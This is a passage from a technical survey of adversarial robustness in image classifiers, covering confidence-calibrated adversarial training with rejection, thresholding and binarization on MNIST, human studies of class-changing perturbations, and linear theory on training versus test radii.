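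where onehot(y) puts all the probability on the correct class. They used ρ = 10, which makes the target fade quickly. With ε = 0.3 and ten classes, a perturbation of 0.03 gives λ = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. The target probability is then about 0.41 for the correct class and 0.065 for each of the others. At 0.15 the correct class gets 0.101, and at 0.3 every class gets exactly 0.1.

Half of each training batch consists of clean images with ordinary labels. For the other half, the attack searches for the perturbation that gives a wrong class the highest confidence. At test time, the network rejects any input whose highest class probability is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that at most 1% of correctly classified clean images are rejected. They hope that the network's low confidence will extend beyond the ball, so that it also rejects larger perturbations.

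Their theoretical result returns to the two points of different classes that lie one training radius apart, here at 0 and ε. If a share p₀ of the data lies at 0, adversarial training has an error of min{p₀, 1 − p₀}. CCAT has none, provided that

$$\lambda(\varepsilon) < \min\Big\{\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},\,\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\Big\}.$$

With p₀ = 0.9, the condition is λ(ε) < 1/9. The fading target meets it because λ(ε) = 0. The best adversarially trained classifier gives the common class 90% probability at both points, so it misclassifies the rarer point. Under CCAT, the classifier gives the correct class 95% probability at the common point and 55% at the rarer point.

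This result concerns accuracy on clean data. An attacker can still move the common point to ε, where the network predicts the other class with 55% confidence. A confidence threshold high enough to reject that prediction would also reject the genuine point at ε. The example includes no perturbation larger than ε, so it doesn't show how confidence behaves outside the ball.

### Results at larger radii

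Stutz and colleagues trained networks at an L∞ radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 (slightly under 8/255) on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The networks trained with TRADES came from its developers. They attacked 1,000 test images with seven kinds of attack and kept the most confident successful attack for each image. Every method could reject inputs, and the table gives the robust error after rejection, in per cent.

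| Method | MNIST 0.3 | MNIST 0.4 | SVHN 0.03 | SVHN 0.06 | CIFAR-10 0.03 | CIFAR-10 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, half clean images | 1.7 | 100.0 | 56.0 | 88.4 | 62.7 | 93.7 |
| Adversarial training, no clean images | 1.7 | 100.0 | 48.3 | 87.1 | 59.9 | 90.3 |
| TRADES | 4.0 | 99.9 | – | – | 43.5 | 81.0 |
| CCAT | 7.4 | 11.9 | 39.1 | 53.1 | 68.4 | 92.4 |

CCAT removes the cliff on MNIST by this measure, but has a higher error at the training radius. It also helps on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 it gives no advantage at either radius over adversarial training without clean images, although its clean error before rejection is much lower (10.1% against 19.4%). TRADES does better at both CIFAR-10 radii, but its network has about ten times as many weights.

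The low confidence extends far from the CIFAR-10 images. When Stutz and colleagues started their attack from random noise, no image passed CCAT's threshold, compared with 75.0% for adversarial training with half clean images. Rejecting noise is evidently much easier than rejecting slightly altered photographs, because an attacker who started from real photographs with a radius of 0.06 could still produce confident errors on most of them.

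### Why error after rejection is a different measure

With a confidence threshold τ, the definition of robust error becomes

$$\mathrm{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{\text{images with a permitted version that has a wrong label and confidence} \ge \tau\}}{\#\{\text{images with a permitted version that has confidence} \ge \tau\}}.$$

The permitted versions of an image include the unaltered image. At a confidence threshold of τ = 0, the error is the ordinary robust error. At a higher threshold, wrong labels with confidence below τ do not count as errors, so a network can have a low error without classifying perturbed images correctly.

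CCAT relies heavily on rejection. In a test with one strong attack at radius 0.03, removing rejection raises its error from 63.0% to 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.5% to 91.0% on SVHN. For adversarial training with half clean images, error rises only from 60.9% to 61.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.9% to 56.9% on SVHN. Stutz and colleagues also note that on MNIST at radius 0.3, nearly all adversarial examples against CCAT change the label, though only some do so with high confidence.

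CCAT therefore does not move the decision boundary outwards. Most of its margins are smaller than the training radius, so its ordinary robustness curve falls at a smaller radius than the one where an adversarially trained MNIST network starts to collapse. It protects the user only if the system can refuse to answer, as when a cheque reader passes an unclear digit to a clerk.

Rejection also makes the same radius an easier target. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a classifier that may reject inputs and has a given robust error at radius ε can be turned into one that never rejects and has at most that error at ε/2. The new classifier works as follows:

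1. Run the original classifier on the input and return its label if it gives one.
2. If it rejects the input, search within ε/2 for a point that it accepts, and return that point's label.

If the original network is robust on a clean image and the perturbed version is at most ε/2 away, the search can always succeed, because the clean image itself is within range. Any point the search accepts is at most ε from the clean image, so its label must be correct. The search is far too slow for a real neural network, but it needs no extra training data.

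The theorem gives a way to judge CCAT's most striking result, an 11.9% error on MNIST at radius 0.4. Tramèr counts rejected clean images as errors, which adds slightly more than a percentage point, so the result implies that a slow classifier exists with an error of about 13% or less at radius 0.2. Ding and colleagues' networks trained at 0.2 and 0.3 have errors of 7.9% and 4.0% at that radius without rejecting any images. By this comparison, the CCAT result is good but doesn't show more robustness than ordinary adversarial training achieves.

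The reverse theorem turns a classifier into a detector at twice the radius. The detector rejects an input whenever some point within the classifier's radius gets a different label. Ding and colleagues' network trained at 0.3 has an error of 8.2% at that radius, so the resulting detector would have an error of at most 8.2% at 0.6 with rejection. It would also reject clean images whose margins are too small, and searching for differently labelled points would again be impractical. So a network whose accuracy without rejection collapses just past 0.3 can still contain enough information to recognise larger attacks.

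### Attacks on CCAT

CCAT's error may be higher than the reported figures, because its networks are hard to attack. On SVHN at radius 0.03, the main attack, which starts from the unaltered image, gives CCAT an error of 4.0% with 40 steps, 5.0% with 200 and 22.8% with 1,000. The error then nearly levels off, reaching 23.3% with 2,000 steps, but all seven attacks combined, with 84 restarts in total, give 39.1%. For adversarial training with half clean images, the best single attack gives 52.1% and the full combination 56.0%.

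The starting point also matters, since 2,000 steps from a random start give an error of only 5.2% on CCAT. The attack also has to undo any step that doesn't raise the wrong class's confidence, and without this backtracking the error falls to 2.6%. A likely reason is that CCAT trains the network to predict nearly uniform probabilities close to the edge of the ball. The confidence there is almost flat, so its gradient does little to guide an attack.

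That is a form of gradient masking, which Stutz and colleagues tried to account for by designing the main attack to maximise confidence in a wrong class and including several attacks that don't use gradients. Even so, large gaps between attacks suggest that a better attack might find more errors. The MNIST figures are less worrying in absolute terms, since the main attack levels off at 4.6% and all the attacks combined reach 7.4%.

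*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) later criticized CCAT for calibrating the probability of the true class during training but rejecting inputs based on the highest probability of any class. On a misclassified input, the highest probability belongs to a wrong class and may not follow the calibration. The attack on CCAT exploits this possibility by searching for the most confident wrong label.

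*Using Reed-Muller Codes for Classification with Rejection and Recovery* (2023) still uses CCAT as its comparison method and describes CCAT as reliably rejecting perturbed inputs. No published attack seems to have broken CCAT specifically, but its popularity as a baseline is weak evidence that it is secure.

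## Why the drop is so sharp on MNIST

Adversarial training has the same objective on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the difference between their robustness curves must come from the images or the networks, and the images are the more likely cause. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, so a network can ignore a pixel's exact brightness and keep only whether it is dark or light. This protects against every change up to a certain size, then stops working for nearly all pixels at once.

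### What the robust network learned

Mądry and colleagues inspected the weights of their robust MNIST network, of a second network trained the same way from different random starting weights, and of an ordinary network. The first layer has 32 filters. Each robust network used only three of them, and each of the three had a single non-zero weight. A filter normally combines a patch of neighbouring pixels, but a filter with one weight only multiplies each pixel by a constant. The layer then subtracts a bias and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function), so its output for a pixel x is

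$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta).$$

This is a thresholding filter. The output is zero for any pixel darker than β/α and rises linearly above that. If α = 1 and β = 0.35, an attacker can raise a black pixel to 0.34 without changing the output.

The second-layer weights of the robust networks were also sparser and covered a wider range of values than those of the ordinary network. In the last layer, the robust networks' biases for the ten digits were far from equal and followed nearly the same pattern in both networks. Mądry and colleagues suggest that some digits are easier to attack and that the networks therefore learned to predict them more cautiously.

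Adversarial training produced all of these features by itself. When Mądry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image. One likely reason is that a ReLU filter removes only changes to dark pixels. If an attacker lowers a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, the output still changes by 0.3α, and the later layers must be robust to that change.

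### Binarizing without adversarial training

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) took the thresholding idea further in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* by rounding every input pixel to 0 or 1. An attacker with a radius of 0.3 can change a rounded pixel only if its original value is between 0.2 and 0.8. In an average MNIST image, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% are in that range, so the attacker can change at most about 47 of the 784 pixels. Without adversarial training, an ordinary convolutional network with these binarized inputs had an error of at most 11.4% under a multi-step gradient attack. The strongest attack by Mądry and colleagues caused an error of 10.7% on their adversarially trained network.

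That comparison overstates the robustness that binarization provides. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which weakens gradient attacks unless they work around it. Schott and colleagues did so by treating the rounding step as if it passed gradients through unchanged, and they also ran attacks that don't use gradients. Their binarized network kept 64% accuracy at radius 0.3, against 88% for Mądry and colleagues' network, although the median distance to an adversarial example was 0.34 for both. Binarization therefore gives an ordinary network a lot of robustness, but adversarial training is better at protecting the remaining grey pixels inside the radius. Those pixels matter because flipping a few is often enough to fool the network. When an attacker could choose any pixels and change them freely, 11 changes fooled the binarized network on half the images.

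Schott and colleagues also tested a classifier that binarizes the image at 0.5 and then compares how well a separate generative model of each digit accounts for it. This classifier was trained without attacks, so it has no training radius. It scored 77% at radius 0.3, which is worse than Mądry and colleagues' network, but its median adversarial distance was 0.44, and it does much better than that network at 0.35.

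The adversarially trained network and the binarized network of Tramèr and colleagues also fail in similar ways. After a rotation of 20 degrees, each still classified more than 95% of the digits correctly, but both fell to 65% accuracy when an attack followed the rotation. This is weak evidence that they rely on the same mechanism.

### A threshold model of the drop

An idealised version of this mechanism produces an abrupt drop in robust accuracy. Suppose that every pixel in the unaltered images is exactly 0 or 1, and that the network classifies all of these images correctly. Suppose also that the network converts each input pixel to 1 if it is at least t and to 0 otherwise.

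1. An attacker with radius ε can raise a black pixel to ε. The pixel flips if ε is at least t.
2. The attacker can lower a white pixel to 1 − ε. The pixel flips if ε is larger than 1 − t.
3. While ε is below both t and 1 − t, no pixel flips. The rest of the network receives exactly the same image as without an attack, so robust accuracy stays at 100%.
4. When ε passes the smaller of the two values, every pixel of one colour can flip. With t = 0.35, an attacker with radius 0.35 can turn any digit into a completely white image. The network gives that image a single label, so it can be right for at most one of the ten digits.

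The robustness curve is flat up to the smaller of t and 1 − t and then falls to about 10% or less. Training at 0.3 rules out only thresholds below 0.3 or above 0.7:

| Threshold t | Radius where accuracy collapses | Passes training at 0.3 | Passes training at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | no | no |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | yes | no |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | yes | yes |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | yes | no |

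Thresholds of 0.35 and 0.50 give the same training loss at radius 0.3, but robustness collapses at radius 0.35 with the first and lasts up to 0.5 with the second. Training at radius 0.4 restricts the threshold to between 0.4 and 0.6, so the collapse comes no earlier than 0.4. For a training radius ε, the permitted interval is 1 − 2ε wide. It shrinks to zero at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey.

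This model of the effect does not describe any trained network, because real MNIST images have some grey pixels and ReLU filters are not perfect steps. The closest published match is a toy classifier that binarizes its input at 0.5 and is highly robust in L∞, described in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019). But binarization can make an image that people read as a one identical to an image they read as a four.

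### Why the collapse comes so soon after the training radius

In the threshold model, a network trained at 0.3 could collapse anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5. If thresholds were spread evenly over that range, about half of such networks would still work at 0.4. Ding, Sharma and colleagues tested four networks trained at 0.3, and none of them worked at 0.4. Something seems to keep the threshold close to the training radius.

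The shape of the ReLU may explain the sharp drop. For a filter ReLU(x − b) with b at or above the training radius ε, a black pixel always gives 0 under attack, while a white pixel gives at least 1 − ε − b. At ε = 0.3, the guaranteed gap between the two outputs is 0.4 for b = 0.3, but only 0.3 for b = 0.4 and 0.2 for b = 0.5. A larger gap makes it easier for the later layers to reach the high confidence that the training loss rewards. Setting b below 0.3 doesn't widen the gap, and it lets changes to black pixels through. The best threshold is therefore exactly the training radius, though this is inferred from the form of the filter and nobody seems to have measured it.

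Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, built a layer of this kind by replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with two fixed filters, ReLU(x − ε) and ReLU(x − (1 − ε)). The first output minus the second is 0 for pixels below ε, rises linearly, and stays at 1 − 2ε for pixels above 1 − ε. A network that uses this difference ignores any change of up to ε to a black or white pixel.

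At a larger test radius ε′, the changes to all the pixels start to get through together. Each pixel's output can now move by ε′ − ε, on a scale that is only 1 − 2ε long. Stretching that scale back to the range from 0 to 1 gives an effective radius of

$$\varepsilon_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\varepsilon'-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

If the rest of the network is no more robust than an ordinary one, its accuracy at ε′ should be roughly that of an ordinary network at the effective radius. Linear interpolation between the scores of Ding, Sharma and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 gives the following predictions for a test radius 0.1 beyond the training radius.

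| Training radius | Test radius | Effective radius | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.125 | about 56% | 48.51% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.167 | about 26% | 0.84% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | about 1% | 0.22% |

This crude calculation explains why the network trained at 0.1 falls more gradually than the others. A larger training radius leaves less of the brightness scale, so each further step does more damage. The real networks fall faster than the ramp predicts. At 0.35, Mądry and colleagues' released network should keep about 56%, but attacks leave only 11.7%. Grey pixels may account for part of the difference, because a ramp built for 0.3 magnifies changes to them by a factor of 2.5.

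The threshold model also explains why the drop is weak in L2. With a threshold of 0.5, flipping one black or white pixel takes a change of 0.5, so a perturbation of L2 radius r can flip up to 4r² pixels. That is 4 pixels at radius 1, 16 at radius 2 and 36 at radius 3. The number grows steadily, and no radius in this range is large enough to flip every pixel at once. Maini and colleagues found the one-weight filters in their L∞-trained MNIST network but not in the networks they trained with L2 or L1 attacks, as the threshold model would suggest.

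### Experiments that change the images

Schmidt and colleagues use two mathematical models to show that the difficulty of learning a robust classifier can depend on the data alone. In the first, each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. Each class has a template, and each value matches it with a probability slightly above one half. If that probability is far enough above one half, a linear classifier can learn the task from a single example with an error of at most 1%. Under L∞ attack, linear classifiers need far more examples, and beyond a certain radius they fail however many they get. But rounding each value back to +1 or −1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so one example is enough again. Since the two values are 2 apart, a change of 1 corresponds to 0.5 on the MNIST scale. In the second model, the values have normally distributed noise around the class centre. No learning method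 can then avoid needing extra examples for robustness, and the number needed grows with the square root of d (up to a logarithmic factor).

The experiments agree with the theory. MNIST networks with the fixed thresholding layer needed far fewer training images to reach a given robust accuracy. Even without adversarial training, the layer gave nearly the best known robustness at a radius of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made no significant difference.

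Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, changed the images themselves and trained new networks on each version. They made MNIST less binary by smoothing it, which adds grey borders to the strokes, and made CIFAR-10 more binary by saturating it, which pushes each colour value towards 0 or 1. At saturation level p, a value x becomes

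$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,\frac{|2x-1|^{2/p}}{2}+\frac12.$$

Level 2 leaves the image unchanged, and an infinite level makes it fully binary. At level 4, a pixel value of 0.7 becomes about 0.82. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Robust accuracy is measured at the training radius, which is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Images | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Robust, adversarial training |
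|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binarized | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| MNIST, original | 99.3 | 99.2 | 95.1 |
| MNIST, smoothed with a 5-pixel window | 99.0 | 98.7 | 89.6 |
| MNIST, smoothed with an 8-pixel window | 99.0 | 97.9 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0 | 85.4 | 43.2 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 4 | 93.8 | 80.4 | 64.0 |
| CIFAR-10, saturation 16 | 92.9 | 79.9 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-10, fully binary | 80.3 | 80.0 | 79.7 |

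Smoothing MNIST hardly changes clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy by up to 12 points. Saturating CIFAR-10 to level 16 lowers an ordinary network's clean accuracy by only 2 points and nearly doubles an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy. Shifting the colours towards grey instead lowers that robust accuracy to 33.0%.

Clean and robust accuracy can diverge like this because a reversible change to the images leaves the best possible clean accuracy the same but can completely change the distances between them. Ding, Lui and colleagues give an example with uniformly random images. If the label depends on whether one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5, an attacker with an L∞ radius of 0.1 can fool a perfect classifier on 20% of the images. If it depends on the average brightness of all 784 pixels, the attacker can fool a perfect classifier on at least 96.8%, because shifting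 every pixel by 0.1 shifts the average by 0.1, and almost all random images have an average close to 0.5.

They also tested two other explanations for the effect of binary pixels. The first is that a pixel at 0 or 1 can only move in one direction, which leaves the attacker less room. But when they let the attack leave the valid brightness range, robust accuracy fell by only 2 points on binarized MNIST and 0.3 points on fully binary CIFAR-10. The second is that binary images of different classes are further apart. To test this, they shrank the binarized MNIST images towards grey until the classes were as close together as in the version smoothed with a 5-pixel window. Robust accuracy was still 98.5% on the shrunken images, compared with 89.6% on the smoothed ones. The threshold model predicts this result, since the shrunken pixels sit at about 0.105 and 0.895, each 0.395 from a threshold of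 0.5.

Weak attacks can't explain the advantage of binary images either. A certified training method guaranteed an error of at most 3.00% on binarized MNIST at radius 0.3, compared with 37.70% on the original images. However, all these experiments measure robustness at the training radius, so they don't show how suddenly it falls beyond that radius.

### Two objections

Maini and colleagues found no consistent relation between the number of thresholding filters in a network and either its final performance or gradient masking. Some networks with more of these filters did better against attacks that use only the predicted label. These results are weaker evidence against the threshold model than they may seem, because the comparison included networks trained against several norms at once and didn't concern the radius at which accuracy collapses. In the threshold model a single filter is enough,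 so what matters is the position of the threshold rather than the number of filters. A direct test would compare β/α in networks trained at several radii with the radius at which each network's accuracy collapses.

Near-binary images can't be necessary for a sudden drop, because accuracy on Fashion-MNIST also drops suddenly past the training radius, and pictures of clothing contain a lot of grey. Ding, Lui and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network had 81.2% clean and 65.3% robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, a gap more like that of CIFAR-10. When they used an edge detector to turn the images into near-binary line drawings, the figures were 87.2% and 86.6%. Judged by this gap, the original dataset is not nearly binary.

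The threshold account may still explain part of the drop. The clothes appear on a plain black background, and a filter with its threshold just above the training radius would remove attacks on the background until the test radius exceeds that threshold. The grey pixels of the clothes would be vulnerable even at small radii. This would cause more loss before the training radius and a smaller drop ratio than on MNIST, as seen in Durgule's networks. Some of the drop is probably unrelated to thresholds, since the curve of an ordinary MNIST network is also steep.

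### What the account predicts for photographs

Brightness values in photographs cover the whole range. If they were spread evenly, the share within ε of any threshold near the middle would be 2ε, or about 6% at a radius of 8/255, 12.5% at 16/255 and 25% at 32/255. The number of pixels an attacker can push across the threshold would grow in proportion to the radius, so accuracy should fall gradually, as it does on CIFAR-10. On MNIST with a threshold of 0.5, the share is also about 6% at a radius of 0.3, but it stays below 20% until the radius reaches 0.5 and then jumps to 100%.

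Training is also less likely to produce thresholds on photographs, because thresholding destroys useful information. Ordinary training reaches 95.0% accuracy on original CIFAR-10 images but only 80.3% on fully binary ones. Tramèr and colleagues know of no cleaning step for ImageNet photographs that is as simple as binarization is for MNIST.

If this account is right, a network trained on saturated CIFAR-10 at 8/255 should keep nearly constant robust accuracy up to that radius, then lose it suddenly somewhere between 8/255 and 0.5. Smoothing MNIST should make its drop gentler. If accuracy on saturated CIFAR-10 declined gradually, black and white pixels would not be enough to cause the sharp drop on MNIST, and the explanation would have to include something else about the dataset, such as how easy the digits are to tell apart.

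## How much robustness larger radii allow

A threshold too close to the training radius causes a loss of robustness that another network could avoid. Some loss at larger radii may be unavoidable, because a large enough change can erase the object in an image. In some cases the classifier may even be right to change its answer, because the image can be changed enough to show a different object.

### The limit at a radius of 0.5

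An attacker with an L∞ radius of 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so robust accuracy at that radius can't exceed the share of the most common class. That share is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11.35% on MNIST, where the most common digit is 1.

This limit can reveal that an attack has failed. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports about 89% adversarial accuracy for a network trained at 0.4 and about 80% for one trained at 0.5, each under the PGD attack used in training. The 80% can't be the true robust accuracy at 0.5, because an attacker could reduce accuracy to chance by submitting the grey image. The usual checks did not reveal this failure. Neither 2,000 steps nor 10 restarts lowered the accuracy significantly, and PGD without any radius reduced it to zero. Carlini and colleagues recommend this last check because an attacker without a radius can always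 swap the image for one of another class, but it shows only that the attack works at some radius, not that it works at 0.5.

On MNIST, the limit hardly matters below a radius of 0.5. The distances that Risse and colleagues measured between images with different labels would allow perfect accuracy up to 0.44. Photographs are even further from the limit at the usual radius of 8/255. An attacker can then completely flatten only images whose values span no more than 16/255, which are almost blank already.

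### Changes that turn one digit into another

Mądry and colleagues wanted the permitted changes to leave an image looking much the same to a person. If a permitted change alters the image's true class, a correct answer counts as an error in robust accuracy.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this assumption on MNIST. Their invariance-based adversarial examples do the reverse of ordinary ones, changing the digit that people see while the network's label stays the same. The automated version of their attack works as follows:

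1. Take a test digit and all the training images of other classes.
2. Shift and rotate the training images slightly, which doesn't change their labels, and pick the one closest to the test digit.
3. Change the test digit towards that image, by no more than the radius at each pixel.
4. Ask people to label the result. The attack succeeds if at least 70% of them agree on a new label.

One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand in a program that enforced the radius. Forty people labelled these images, which were mixed with unaltered digits. The table gives the share of images on which people switched to a new label.

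| L∞ radius | Automated attack | Edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The standard test counts any prediction other than the original label as an error, so a network that always agreed with people would do badly on it. Judging by the hand-edited digits, its robust accuracy would be at most 74% at a radius of 0.3 and 12% at 0.4. A very low score at 0.4 is therefore not a defect in itself, and a network shouldn't keep the original label after every change of that size.

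Still, changes to the digits don't explain why networks trained at 0.3 collapse. On the images that people relabelled at 0.4, Tramèr and colleagues found that a network trained at 0.3 gave the new label only 16% of the time, compared with 51% for an undefended ResNet-18. Networks trained at smaller radii also collapse before most of the digits have changed. Ding and colleagues' network trained at 0.2 loses 91 points of accuracy between 0.2 and 0.3, although hand-editing at 0.3 changed the digit in only about a quarter of the images. Their network trained at 0.4 still gives the original label on 77% of images at 0.4, so the test doesn't force accuracy to zero at that radius.

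Just past its training radius, an MNIST network can make both kinds of mistake, because it loses its resistance to meaningless changes at about that radius but still tends to ignore meaningful ones. Tramèr and colleagues found that a network trained at a radius of 0.2 is more vulnerable than an undefended one to invariance attacks at 0.3 and above.

The same problem affects networks with proven robustness. One MNIST network has a certified accuracy of at least 87% at radius 0.4. On the 100 images from the automated attack at that radius, its labels matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, they matched people's labels 12% of the time.

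A toy example shows how a network can score so well at a radius where the true class changes. Suppose the label is the sign of one input value, which is always +0.5 or −0.5, so a change larger than 0.5 can alter the true class. A second value is +1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general, but cleaning the dataset has removed most of the unusual cases, so in the remaining data this value matches the label 95% of the time. A classifier that reads only the second value scores 95% even against changes of 0.99. Tramèr and colleagues suggest a real example on MNIST, where the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to identify an 8 and is robust to changes of 0.4. When they added small shifts and rotations to the training attack, high robust accuracy became harder to reach at large radii. The networks also agreed with people more often, though still less often than an undefended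 network did.

### What people see in altered photographs

The best evidence on CIFAR-10 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Its best network reached 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled the 2,629 altered images that the network got wrong. An altered image counted as valid if at least two of these four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. Most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network on 39% of the invalid images, and the rest of the invalid images showed no clear object.

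Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. This probably overestimates the human limit, because the attack was designed to fool the network, not people. Bartoldson and colleagues separately got a similar number by fitting curves to the performance of networks of many sizes, trained on up to 100 million synthetic images. The fitted robust accuracy levels off near 90% however much computation goes into training.

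Invalid images therefore make up 28% of the best network's errors at 8/255, or about 7 of its 26 percentage points of error. Without them, its accuracy would be 79.49% and estimated human accuracy would be 96.46%. The share is smaller for the network that Ding and colleagues trained at 8/255. It gets 54% of images wrong at that radius, so even 10 points of unavoidable error would be less than a fifth of its errors.

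This limit must matter more as the radius grows, since an attacker with a larger radius can still make every smaller change. Nobody seems to have repeated the human study at 16/255, where Ding and colleagues' network has lost another 34 points of accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and other work that used changes of 32/255 to blend one class into another. However, Ding and colleagues' network already has under 2% accuracy at 24/255. So changes to the true class can explain a small part of the CIFAR-10 loss up to 8/255 and an unknown, larger part beyond it.

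The limit on the radius varies between datasets. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-100 that made people see a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of the sea. *SORA* lowers the radius to 3/255 for a dataset of greyscale tissue images, partly to avoid changing the true class. In a study reported in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people spotted altered images more than 80% of the time at 8/255, but a visible change can leave the object perfectly recognisable.

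There is also direct evidence that flaws in the networks themselves reduce accuracy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, altered random noise until a network assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence, then estimated the number of independent directions in which such images vary. The estimate was about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. A set of images that varies in nearly every direction comes close to every photograph, so a small change to a photograph is enough to reach it. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions had higher robust accuracy at 8/255, but even the most robust ones confidently assigned to a class a vast number of images that people would not put there.

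### Counting only changes that keep the class

One remedy is to leave class-changing perturbations out of the robustness curve. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) works out the effect on a linear classifier when the true labels also follow a linear rule. It counts only perturbations that leave the true rule's score unchanged, so the attacker can move only at right angles to the true weights.

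If the inputs are normally distributed and the labels contain no noise, the error under these restricted attacks at radius ε equals the ordinary robust error at a smaller radius, ρε. For L2 attacks, ρ is the sine of the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. At an angle of 30 degrees, ρ is 0.5, so restricted attacks of size 1.0 cause the same error as unrestricted attacks of size 0.5. If the learned weights point in the same direction as the true ones, ρ is 0 and restricted attacks don't increase the error.

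The restriction therefore stretches the curve horizontally by a constant factor, so a sharp drop would still occur, but at a larger radius. It also excludes harmless changes that shift the true score without changing the class, so it understates the remaining vulnerability. The result holds for any linear classifier with these data, however it was trained, and involves only the test radius, not the training radius.

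### What theory says about a larger training radius

Two theoretical results concern how large the training radius can get before training changes qualitatively. Neither varies the test radius separately, so they do not bear directly on the loss of robustness beyond the training radius.

Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training*, studied linear regression with d inputs and n training examples under L2 attacks. They proved that the transition happens at a radius of the order of √(d/n). At much smaller radii, adversarial training follows almost the same path as ordinary training and ends at almost the same weights. The weights differ significantly when the radius is much larger, and if d also grows in proportion to n, the adversarially trained weights shrink to zero, so the model gives the same prediction for every input.

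Neural networks have no such formula, so Xing and colleagues instead used the largest radius at which the adversarial training loss stays below the test loss of an ordinary network. For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the ordinary test loss was 0.1837. The adversarial training loss was 0.1802 at a radius of 0.5/255 and 0.2148 at 1/255, which puts the transition at about 0.5/255. The standard radius of 8/255 is 16 times as large.

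This phase transition is gradual, despite its name. Xing and colleagues stress that it describes an order of magnitude, not an exact point. In their experiment, accuracy under attack at the training radius fell steadily, from 94.1% with ordinary training to 89.8% at 0.5/255, 87.2% at 1/255 and 81.0% at 2/255.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed a simplified transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns through a mechanism called attention how much weight to give each one. In their model, one patch contains a signal of length ‖μ‖ that determines the class, and the others contain only noise. What happens depends on the size of the radius τ relative to ‖μ‖:

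- If τ is well below ‖μ‖, by a factor that grows slowly with the size of the network, attention learns as it does in ordinary training.
- If τ is larger but still at most of the order of ‖μ‖, attention hardly learns, the patches keep nearly equal weights, and the transformer behaves like a linear model.
- If τ is larger still, the network makes many errors on new data.

For the first two ranges, they proved that the robust test error is at most

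$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\big(1-\tau/\|\mu\|\big)^2\Big),$$

where SNR measures the strength of the signal relative to the noise, d is the size of a patch and C is a constant. If the product C·d·SNR² is 10, the bound is 0.005% at τ = 0, 8% at half of ‖μ‖ and 67% at 0.8 of ‖μ‖. The usable radius is therefore limited by the signal, and the guarantee weakens gradually as τ approaches it. The same radius applies in training and testing throughout.

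### Theory with separate training and test radii

The sharp drop occurs when the test radius exceeds the training radius, so the most relevant theories treat the two radii as separate variables. The available theories of this kind all concern linear classifiers.

Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2023), in *Why Adversarial Training Can Hurt Robust Accuracy*, placed two classes a distance r apart along one input value and filled the other d − 1 values with noise. Their attacker may change only the informative value, which they call a directed attack. With fewer training examples than noise values, the error at any fixed test radius below r/2 rises with the training radius. Their formula for the trained weights implies that, while both radii are below r/2, the robust error is

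$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{(r/2-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{tr}})(r/2-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{te}})}{\gamma\sigma}\right),$$

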